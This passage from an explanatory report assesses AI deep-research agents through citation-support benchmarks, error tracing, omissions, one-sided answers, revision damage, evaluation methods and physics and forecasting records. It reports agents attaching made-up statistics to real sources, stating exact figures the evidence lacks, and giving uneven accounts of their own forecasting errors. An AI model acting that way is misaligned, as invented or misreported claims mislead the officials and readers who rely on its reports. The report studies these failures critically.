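In the most direct test of this, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports with a web search agent, using questions from two collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A parser split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. For each pair, a program checked whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

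If a GPT-5.4 report with 100 citations matched the model's average, all 100 links would open and about 94 would lead to a page on the right topic, but only about 48 would lead to a page that supports the sentence. A reader who only glanced at each page would therefore accept roughly 46 citations that do not support the report's claims.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 99 working links, 96 relevant pages and 77 that supported the claim. GPT-5 Mini was the weakest of the commercial models, with 39 supporting pages. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report.

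Newer versions were not always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%, up from 52% for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 69%, higher than all but one of the other models. So a reader can't assume that a more capable model will cite more accurately.

The method deserves some suspicion. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the AI judge by reviewing between 50 and 100 of its decisions, but they don't say how often they agreed with it. They describe a pool of 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on about 30 of them.

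More importantly, a sentence may still be true even if its citation failed, because citations failed not only when the page contradicted the sentence but also when the page lacked the fact or the judge was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the parser applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to support. The researchers also fetched the pages themselves, so a page could have changed since the agent read it. For the relevance test, they cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, which is less than two printed pages. They don't mention doing this for the support test, where it would have been a bigger problem because the evidence is often further down the page.

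Most of these choices lower the scores, but at least one raises them by allowing the judge to pass a sentence whose facts were merely consistent with the page.

Other evidence suggests the problem is real, though its size is less certain. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, describes a test in which Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, but more than half of its cited statements misrepresented the source in at least one subtle way. The errors included misread results, findings taken out of context and added details. About half of the references from Google's and Perplexity's agents had fake authors or titles.

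Wong and colleagues also tried OpenAI's agent on a question about cancer immunotherapy. It produced a table of evidence in under eight minutes, and they found no errors when they compared its content and citations with the original papers. One good result doesn't offset the larger test, but it does show that reports can vary widely around the average. A reader whose first report is flawless may well expect the next one to be flawless too.

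DeepResearch Bench also checked citations against their sources, and Rao and colleagues give its results as 78% accuracy for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. These scores are much higher than most of those from Onweller and colleagues, even though the systems are older and many of the questions are the same. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted differently, so a reader should put little weight on any single percentage. The gap between relevance and support is better evidence, because Onweller and colleagues measured both on the same citations. For every commercial model, support was at least 18 points lower than relevance.

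### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two models could use their tools, mainly to search, before writing. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, but the share of citations that supported the claim fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
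| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model credits facts to the wrong page more often when it has more pages to combine. That is plausible, and Hirsch and colleagues also found that agents do badly when they merge documents. But more searching probably also changes the kind of report a model writes. A model that can search only twice probably writes a short report with simple claims, while after 150 searches it can write a long one full of specific numbers, each of which a page has to confirm. Longer passages also contain more uncited sentences for the parser to attach to a citation. Since the researchers published no sample sizes for these percentages, the sudden drop for GPT-5.4 at the end could be partly noise.

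Whatever the cause, a long list of sources is not a sign of a reliable report. Rao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with dead links, in which GPT-5.1 returned about 46 links per question and 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11 and 4.2% were dead. Extra searching may still be worthwhile because it can find material that a quick search misses, but the reader has to check more of the results.

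### Where the errors enter

A failed citation can mean that the agent made something up or that it had good evidence but linked to the wrong page, and a reader can't tell which. Hirsch and colleagues could, because they had complete logs of three open-source agents, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They also checked each claim against the text the agent had retrieved, which avoids the problem of pages that have since changed or disappeared.

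For each component of an agent, they compared its sentences with the material it had received and sorted the mistakes into four types.

1. Hallucination: the material does not support the sentence.
2. Reliance on uncited input: the material supports the sentence, but only through notes that carried no citation.
3. Uncited output: the notes had citations, and the component dropped all of them.
4. Insufficient citations: the sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs.

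Components that summarised or quoted one document at a time made few mistakes. MS-Agent's summaries were wrong in 0.9% of sentences, and 6.4% of its extracted quotations lost important context. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had an error rate of 14.9% for the same kind of summary. AI-Q's search component summarised all the pages from a search together, and 62% of its sentences contained a mistake. The components that wrote research notes from such material had error rates between 47% and 71%.

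Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in the finished reports, the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues, because a sentence that needs a citation but has none counts as a failure.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, the component that assembles the text, even though the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its own sentences and the note-taking component in 71%. This is partly because many faulty notes never reach the report, and partly because of how errors are traced. The procedure starts from the final sentence, works backwards and stops at the first component where it finds a mistake. If a research note contained made-up information and the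 orchestrator then dropped a citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure therefore probably understates how often problems begin in earlier components.

About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. Hallucinations made up roughly 31% of all of AI-Q's final errors. Together with the recall figure, this means that about 41 of every 100 sentences needing a citation lacked proper support, and that the agent had invented something in about 13 of those. The other 28 may be true, but the reader can't confirm them from the links. The figure of 13 may be too low because of the way the tracing stops.

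The share of errors that were hallucinations differed greatly between systems. Hallucinations made up about 11% of MS-Agent's final errors and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. Many of MS-Agent's other errors came from citations that pointed to internal notes. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached a precise, made-up statistic to a real source that did not contain it. This is probably the most dangerous kind of error for a policy report, because a sentence with a number and a link looks like the best-supported one on the page.

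The AI judge is again a weak point. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time. That is good enough to compare components, but not to decide whether a particular sentence is sound.

Hirsch and colleagues used the diagnosis to try two simple repairs on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the research notes, and in the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each repair raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to almost 70%, on a set of 50 English questions. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so some of the gain may be chance. Even if the whole gain is real, about three in ten sentences still lacked proper support.

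### The newest agents

Agents changed quickly in the second half of 2026, and most of the support rates above come from older ones. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer products on 40 tasks and scored each report's evidence from 0 to 100, based on the quality of its sources and how well those sources supported its claims. The scores included 86 for ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6, 77 for Kimi K3, 70 for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for Google's agent, which ran the small Gemini 3.7 Flash. Qwen's agent came last with 40.

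A score of 86 does not mean that 86% of the citations supported their claims, because the AI judge checked only claims that seemed important to the result and never counted supported citations. When people compared pairs of reports on their evidence, the system's preferences matched theirs only 58.75% of the time, its worst result on any aspect of quality. Some of the researchers work for Meituan, whose own agent came a close second. The scores still suggest that products differ widely, so readers can infer little about other agents from evidence that one has improved.

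Even a high support rate would not show that a report's claims are true, because a cited page can support a claim and be wrong. According to the August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, no existing benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### How often people make the same mistake

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with the sources they cited. It estimates that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and that 8.0% contained a major error, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all.

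In one major error, an article said that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher figure, 25.4%, because some studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of statements. This inflates the rate, since authors often cite the same reference several times. When the researchers corrected for this, their 2015 estimate fell to 17.0%. A separate recalculation from 2017, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gave 14.5%.

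Claude Opus 4.5 failed a little more often than medical authors (23% against 17%), and GPT-5.4 failed about three times as often. The comparison is rough, since people checked the medical citations and an AI judge checked the models'. The human authors had the advantage of writing about their own field, for journals with editors and reviewers, and nobody assigned their citations to earlier sentences by a fixed rule. But the models were judged more leniently in one respect. Many of the medical studies counted it as an error to cite a review article for another team's finding, while the AI judge would accept that if the fact appeared on the page. A fair test would give the same checkers a mix of human and AI reports without saying which was which.

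Taken at face value, the rates imply that a text with 75 citations would contain about 13 errors if a medical researcher wrote it, 17 if Claude Opus 4.5 did and 39 if GPT-5.4 did. About six of the researcher's 13 errors would be major. How many of the models' errors would be major is unknown, because Onweller and colleagues gave a slightly wrong figure and a completely unsupported claim the same score of zero.

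## Shallow analysis, one-sidedness and false confidence

A report can pass every citation check and still mislead its reader. It may leave out important evidence, count repeats of one finding as separate findings, apply a study's findings to people it didn't cover, present one side of a dispute as settled, or state an exact figure that nobody could know. Researchers have found all of these faults in leading agents, but they can't yet measure them nearly as well as dead links.

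Suppose a health ministry asks whether to give a certain phone app to everyone with high blood pressure. The app and all the numbers are invented. The report says:

> Eleven publications report that the app lowers blood pressure. In a randomised trial, systolic pressure fell by 6.2 points more among users than among non-users. Nine in ten users would recommend the app. Giving it to all two million patients would therefore lower their blood pressure by about 6.2 points.

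The first three sentences are true, and their sources support them. But all eleven publications describe the same trial. Its 140 participants were volunteers under 50 who used the app for eight weeks, while most of the two million patients are older and would need it for years. The trial's results are consistent with any effect between 0.5 and 12 points. The report doesn't mention two larger trials that found no effect after a year. A checker who opened every link and read closely would learn about the volunteers, but nothing on those pages would lead her to the two omitted trials.

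### A list of failures

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, tried to list all the ways AI-written research reports fail. Seven specialists rewrote the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench with stricter instructions. These tasks and 419 checklist items for grading the reports make up a benchmark called FINDER. The team then studied about 1,000 reports. They used five language models to propose labels for the failures, and human experts helped refine these over three rounds into a list of 14 types, called DEFT.

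| Stage | Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| | Misunderstanding the request | 10.6% |
| | Sticking to a plan that no longer works | 5.6% |
| | Too narrow an analysis | 0.9% |
| Retrieval | Too little outside information | 16.3% |
| | No verification of sources | 8.7% |
| | Inconsistent use of several sources | 2.9% |
| | Treating weak and strong sources alike | 2.9% |
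| | Finding key information but not using it | 2.3% |
| Writing | Invented content | 19.0% |
| | Wrong format, style or tone | 10.7% |
| | Lack of rigour, including unwarranted confidence | 4.3% |
| | Padding | 2.5% |
| | Poor structure | 2.3% |

Invented content is the largest type, and it includes much more than references. Kimi K2's essay on famous investors gave a supposedly audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023 for the family fund of private investor Duan Yongping. Such figures are generally not public, so the number is probably made up.

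These figures are shares of failures, not of reports, so a reader can't use them to estimate how often each fault occurs. The figure for invention may also be too high for ordinary use. Some FINDER tasks asked for things that an agent could not do, such as interviewing five to eight industry experts. An agent should say so, but few users would make such requests. The labelling is also open to doubt. In the one full failure analysis that the paper prints, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled two dates in July 2025 "entirely false future events", although the study came out that December. An AI coder that mistakes recent events for inventions will overcount inventions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report good agreement between an AI coder and human experts, but only on the three broad stages.

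### Missing evidence and sources that agents count instead of weighing

Omissions are hard for readers to notice because the missing points are often ones that only a knowledgeable person would expect. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents from 2025 on 101 questions, using 2,593 grading criteria. Google's agent met 67.7% of the weighted criteria, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. In about half of the failures, the agent either missed a requirement that the question left unstated, such as mentioning side effects when explaining a treatment, or listed facts without connecting them. The agents did much better on clear writing and on following instructions, so a report can read well and answer the question asked while still leaving out points the reader doesn't know to ask about.

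Sometimes the agent has retrieved the missing evidence but doesn't use it. Zhan and colleagues sorted the passages that six agents had retrieved into groups with similar content, to measure how strongly the agents favour what many pages repeat. Among the quarter of groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. All six agents favoured the large groups.

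Part of the gap may arise because the researchers counted a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, and a large group offers more chances of that. Still, the pattern fits the blood pressure example, in which eleven publications outweighed two better trials. Goldman's calculation shows that repetition is good evidence only when the sources reached their findings independently, but web pages often copy one another.

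The agents also favoured what they found early, even when later searches had turned up more relevant pages. When the researchers traced how errors led to other errors, they found that more than 57% of the errors that led to others in Google's and OpenAI's agents came from the first third of the process. The agents also dropped some of the user's conditions, from 4% for OpenAI's to 28% for Salesforce's.

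These percentages would probably be lower on everyday questions, because Zhan and colleagues built their test from the questions on which two other agents had done worst and added 25 that have no answer. The comparisons between agents are therefore more useful than the absolute rates.

### Broad conclusions and exact numbers

In one of their cases, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues asked Google's agent to estimate the Chinese market for carbon contact strips on city railways. These strips carry current from the overhead line to a train. The agent assumed that operators replace them about six times a year, a figure it took from a 2017 report on high-speed trains, which run under quite different conditions. It also found and cited a 2023 paper on unusual strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but did not use it in the estimate. Both sources are real and on the subject, but the agent wrongly applied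 a finding about one kind of railway to another, much as the invented health report applied a finding about young volunteers to older patients.

Exact numbers can make this sort of problem harder to notice. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on filling in 100 tables, each with 64 cells about eight companies or similar subjects. Some cells needed only a published figure, but most required a calculation, a forecast or a choice between conflicting sources. For some, the right answer was that no figure was available. GPT-5.5 did best, with 33% of the points. Two annotators classified 500 of the failures.

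| Failure | Four best models | Five other models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure where the evidence gives only a range or nothing | 22% | 38% |
| Right inputs, wrong calculation | 31% | 24% |
| Choosing a source without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Drifting from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failing to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

In one cell, the correct answer was that the company does not disclose the figure. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available and explained why. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range and explained how it had estimated it. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave an exact number and cited an anonymous blog. If the blog contains that number, the citation is accurate, and readers will notice the problem only if they ask how the blogger could know the number.

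The stronger models more often failed in the calculation. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers needed to work out the Chinese carmaker BYD's gross profit per car, but multiplied the car business's profit margin by the whole company's revenue. A citation check would not have caught this, because every input would have passed. With the inputs that Xie and colleagues list, the result is about 36,800 yuan per car instead of 28,500, which is 29% too high. They describe it as 34% too low, which must be a mistake.

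Xie and colleagues' conclusion that finding sources is no longer the main difficulty seems too strong. The nine models averaged only 33% of the points on cells that needed only a published figure, compared with 26% on the calculations. The limit of 30 minutes for 64 cells, about 28 seconds each, must also have lowered all the scores. But the classification shows that better searching alone would not fix most of the errors.

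Zhan and colleagues tested the same weakness more directly with 25 unanswerable questions. They took questions with known answers and changed a detail, such as a date, so that no answer fitted. They ran each question twice and gave credit if either run was right. Google's agent never recognised that a question had no answer. Grok did so for 8% of the questions, OpenAI's agent for 28% and Perplexity's for 32%. Qwen's agent reached 72% and Salesforce's 80%, but neither answered any of the 25 questions that did have answers. A high rate of abstention therefore doesn't prove that a system can tell which questions are unanswerable. Training that rewards guessing probably partly explains why other agents tried to answer questions that had no answer.

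### One side of a dispute

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how one-sided answers to contested questions were. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides, and added 135 questions from specialists. In August 2025 they put all 303 to nine search engines and research agents. A language model split each answer into statements, and the researchers computed eight measures.

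1. One-sided answers: the share of answers to debate questions that lack either a statement for or a statement against the position implied in the question.
2. Overconfident answers: the share that are one-sided and also get the top score, 5 out of 5, for confidence of tone.
3. Relevant statements: the share of statements that help to answer the question.
4. Uncited sources: the share of listed sources that the text never cites.
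5. Unsupported statements: the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.
6. Source necessity: the share of listed sources that a reader would need in order to confirm everything the sources support.
7. Citation accuracy: the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
8. Citation thoroughness: of all the cases in which a listed source supports a statement, the share that the text cites.

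The last five concern sources, and their results were as uneven as those in the previous section. The agents' results on the first two follow, with those of GPT-5's ordinary web search for comparison.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 142 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30 |
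| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 24 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 37 |

An answer counts as balanced if even one sentence takes the other side. GPT-5's deep research mode wrote 142 statements per answer on average, yet more than half of its answers contained no opposing statement. Many of the questions are leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and agents tend to go along with the premise. Venkit and colleagues show GPT-5's agent giving one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. If one official asks why a policy failed and another asks why it succeeded, each may therefore get an equally well-sourced report that supports the premise of the question.

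Copilot's result shows why readers shouldn't judge a report by its tone. It almost never gave both sides, yet none of its one-sided answers got the top score for confidence. Perplexity's ordinary search engine was also one-sided, on over 83% of the debate questions, but it sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers. Deep research modes hedge more, which is an improvement, but readers may take the cautious wording as a sign that the agent has considered the other side.

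Some of the numbers in *DeepTRACE* (ICLR 2026) look doubtful. Gemini's reports averaged 24 statements, which is surprisingly few, and the AI judge called only 12% of them relevant, so the program that copied the reports may have missed much of the text, including opposing arguments. GPT-5's agent scored exactly 87.5% on three of the measures and 12.5% on a fourth, an odd coincidence for averages over hundreds of answers. The measure of one-sidedness also can't distinguish bias from a justified conclusion. On some contested questions the evidence does favour one side, and adding a weak objection for balance doesn't improve a report. The paper is strong evidence that agents often leave out the other side, but much weaker evidence about which agent does so most.

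### Asking the agent to fix it

A reader who spots one of these faults may ask the agent for a new version. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* that this is riskier than it sounds. They had five agents write reports, graded the reports against lists of points a good report should cover, and gave the agents simulated feedback. After each revision, they checked whether the agent had made the requested change and how many of the points it had already covered had got worse.

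When the feedback asked for one missing point, the agents supplied it in full at least 90% of the time, but the same revisions damaged 24% to 39% of the points the first version had covered. Even when the feedback was only about format, such as adding bullet points or a short summary, the revisions damaged 14% to 28% of those points. Averaged over all kinds of feedback, the share of points damaged ranged from 16% to 28%.

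The researchers also asked each agent to reflect on its report and revise it. Only one of the five noticeably improved its coverage, by about four points. Perplexity's agent did worst, and after revision most of its citations no longer supported their claims. Further rounds didn't solve the problem, because agents undid their earlier corrections. Using better instructions or a separate model for revising didn't solve it either.

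Some of this damage may be noise, because an AI judge may grade the same passage differently a second time. The agents also ran on fairly small or older models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and newer ones may revise more carefully. But anyone who has checked a report and then asks for one correction should compare the two versions in full, or make the correction by hand.

### Coverage, reasoning and synthesis in late 2026

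The best recent comparison is *CompareDR* (November 2026), whose evidence scores appeared in the previous section. Wu and colleagues also scored how fully each report answers the question, how good its reasoning is and how well it combines its findings.

| System | Coverage | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 93 | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| LongCat | 94 | 84 | 83 | 79 |
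| Kimi K3 | 91 | 77 | 70 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87 | 70 | 52 | 58 |
| MiniMax M3 | 84 | 61 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 79 | 59 | 36 | 47 |
| DuMate | 83 | 50 | 35 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81 | 46 | 36 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 70 | 40 | 16 | 14 |

The coverage scores can't be compared with the reasoning and synthesis scores, so the table doesn't show that agents cover a subject well but reason badly. Wu and colleagues graded coverage against fixed criteria, so 93 means that a report met nearly all of them. For reasoning and synthesis, an AI judge only compared the reports with one another. The nine scores in each of those columns average 50, and would do so however good or bad the reports were. LongCat's 83 for reasoning means that its reports usually beat the others, and Qwen's 16 means that its reports usually lost.

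Comparisons within a column are more informative. Gemini 3.7 Flash is only 12 points behind ChatGPT on coverage but 46 behind on synthesis. Even allowing for the different scales, two reports that cover the same topics can differ greatly in how well they synthesize them. LongCat's lead calls for some caution because LongCat is Meituan's own agent.

### Depth or the appearance of depth

All these scores are based on lists of criteria, people's preferences between reports, or AI judges that imitate one or the other. Under any of these methods, a report can score higher for looking thorough.

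A rubric, or list of criteria, mostly records whether something is present. One rubric from Sharma and colleagues gives five points to an essay on social media if it identifies at least five areas of society, which an agent can do by adding headings. Other criteria cover whether the essay connects its evidence, but these are harder to apply. When the AI judges could only pass or fail a criterion, their agreement with human graders was 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. When they could also give partial credit, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. This matters for judging depth, because a shallow treatment of the right topic is the obvious case for partial credit. Sharma and colleagues recommend that people write the criteria themselves, briefly and with examples. Letting a language model expand the wording lowered agreement by 15 to 20 points.

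Preferences have a different weakness, which is that experts often disagree about which report is better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts, most of them computer scientists, rank reports on questions in computer science. Two experts who saw the same pair of reports agreed only 55% of the time on which was better or whether they were tied. The experts seem to have valued different things. For example, one expert's rankings followed her ratings of coverage and relevance, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims.

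An AI judge's scores matched the experts' ratings in 67% of comparisons when the experts judged reports on questions close to their own field, but in 59% when they judged answers to questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew intimately. These figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons respectively, so the gap could be due to chance. Hwang and colleagues take it to mean that an AI judge resembles a general researcher in the field more than a specialist. If they are right, a report can satisfy both the AI judge and a general researcher while a specialist finds it thin.

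*CompareDR* includes a more direct test. Wu and colleagues improved 40 reports and made 40 worse, and had people confirm the changes. Their AI judge recognised 80% of the improvements but only 48% of the deteriorations, although it had matched human preferences between whole reports 86% of the time. A judge can therefore be good at picking the better of two reports and still miss about half of the cases where a report has been made worse.

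Hwang and colleagues accept using preferences to rank systems over many reports, but not to judge a single report or a particular quality such as coverage. For that, they recommend asking people to rate the quality itself, under the same instructions as the AI judge. When the rating needs deep knowledge, specialists should write the questions and assess the answers. This is slow. Their experts took about 90 minutes to rate and rank three reports this way.

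## Whether success on checkable questions justifies trust in a report

Few readers can have a specialist assess each report, so many will look at how the system has done on other questions. Goldman wrote that a track record is perhaps the best evidence a novice has about a human expert. Applied to AI, the argument is that if a system was right on most of a set of questions with known answers, its report on a similar question is probably right too.

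The argument depends on four conditions.

1. The new question resembles the old ones in whatever makes a question easy or hard for the system. Sharing a subject isn't enough.
2. The same version of the model, with the same tools and instructions, produced both the record and the report. A newer version may be worse at the task, as Claude Opus 4.6 was at citing pages that support its claims.
3. Nobody selected the record. Providers can publish the tests on which a model did well, and users tend to remember the reports that turned out right.
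4. Errors would have come to light. If a ministry has used fifty reports without a complaint but checked none of them, it has a record of fifty reports without a complaint, which is a different thing from fifty correct reports.

Resemblance matters most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system is right on 98% of questions like those in its test and on 40% of other questions. A reader who thinks it equally likely that her question is of either sort should expect it to be right with probability

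0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%.

A perfect test score would raise this by one point, while finding out which sort of question she has would raise or lower it by 29.

### A near-perfect record in physics

Some of the best evidence that AI can be trusted on hard questions comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring specialties much longer. Many of the specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a condition, such as the number of dimensions, so that nobody could look up the answer or guess it from the old one. The agents could search the web and run code, but got no hints.

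GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open models 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra still solved 46. Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right.

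The researchers kept problems whether or not agents could solve them, so this record was not selected to make the agents look good or bad. But the record is short. Each agent had one run, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

The grading may not have exposed every error. The researchers graded only final answers, so an agent could get full marks with a gap in its reasoning. They also describe going back to the experts only where Astra seemed to be wrong, so if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been marked correct. Two solvers working independently are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer when it is a long decimal number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help with their solutions.

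Another physics test gave much lower scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results or to work out what follows when a theoretical condition changes, and graded the parts of each problem separately. The models got 49% to 68% of the derivations entirely right and, without tools, 19% to 74% of the changed-condition problems. Tools helped four of them complete more problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two tests used different problems and grading, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only one would have a very different idea of how good AI is at theoretical physics from someone who had seen only the other.

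A poor record on checkable questions can be as misleading as a good one, because some tests are faulty. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They found broken evaluations, and models that scored close to the maximum.

How much of this carries over to a report? Chandra and colleagues point out that physics researchers reach a concrete calculation only after they have built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a more tractable problem when the first one proves too hard, and they tend to propose problems that focus on details people find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions.

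The two kinds of work seem to differ in whether a computer can check the result, rather than in difficulty. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which is far harder than anything in a typical policy report. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, unlike a recommendation on school reform.

So the physics record is a good reason to trust a strong agent's calculation when the report states the inputs and the method, but a weaker reason to trust its choice of inputs or method. GPT-5.5 got BYD's profit per car wrong because it used the wrong revenue figure, though it multiplied correctly. Two weaker agents in the physics test, Gemini and one of the open models, made a similar mistake when they found the right paper for a four-dimensional problem but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

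### Forecasts

Forecasting is closer to the judgment that goes into a report. A forecaster has to find and weigh incomplete evidence, and later events settle who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

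AI models' early forecasting results were poor. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a live 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did not significantly beat always guessing 50%. On ForecastBench, a 2024 benchmark where lower scores are better, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The best models of the time scored about 0.136 by themselves and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. Professionals were still well ahead in early 2025, when the forecasting platform Metaculus headlined its results "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026).

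According to *Save 2050* (2026), by August 2026 AI systems consistently beat the public in open tournaments, roughly matched active human forecasters and were approaching the level of top professional teams, at about a dollar per forecast. The paper proposes a worldwide AI prediction system, so this claim may be optimistic, but it fits the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an extrapolation of ForecastBench scores in which AI matches superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

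The football World Cup provided a cleaner test, because no model could have learned the results in training. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, which is a demanding standard. All four picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. Independent experts would often agree too, because many matches have an obvious favourite, but a ministry that gets the same forecast from four models has probably still learned much less than it would from four independent experts.

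After each match, the agents saw the final score and reviewed their forecasts. When its pick was wrong, one agent reported that it had made an error in 36% of cases, and another did so in 86%. The outcome alone doesn't show which agent was more honest, because a sound forecast can fail when the weaker team wins.

These results are a fair reason to take a good AI system's forecasts about as seriously as an experienced amateur's. They apply less well to a forecast in an AI research report. The successful systems that *Save 2050* describes combine several models, search repeatedly and adjust the probabilities afterwards, while an ordinary research agent may write "demand will probably recover by spring" without doing any of this. Tournament questions are also precise and dated before the forecasting starts, whereas an agent writing a report must turn a vague concern into such a question itself,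 and most of the report's conclusions never get a date.

### Uneven ability

The classic evidence against trusting an AI's report because it succeeds on checkable questions is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Business Data Solutions, 2026) summarises the results. On 18 small tasks about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. But on a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that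 had it.

Both tasks were ordinary consulting work, so success on the first would have seemed a good reason to use GPT-4 for the second. The researchers call the boundary between the two a "jagged frontier". But they had designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail at it, so the experiment can't show how often such cases occur. It also measured people using a model, not the model alone, and GPT-4 is long obsolete.

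AI performance has remained uneven since GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of how its researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An outsider would probably consider both kinds of work routine engineering at an AI company.

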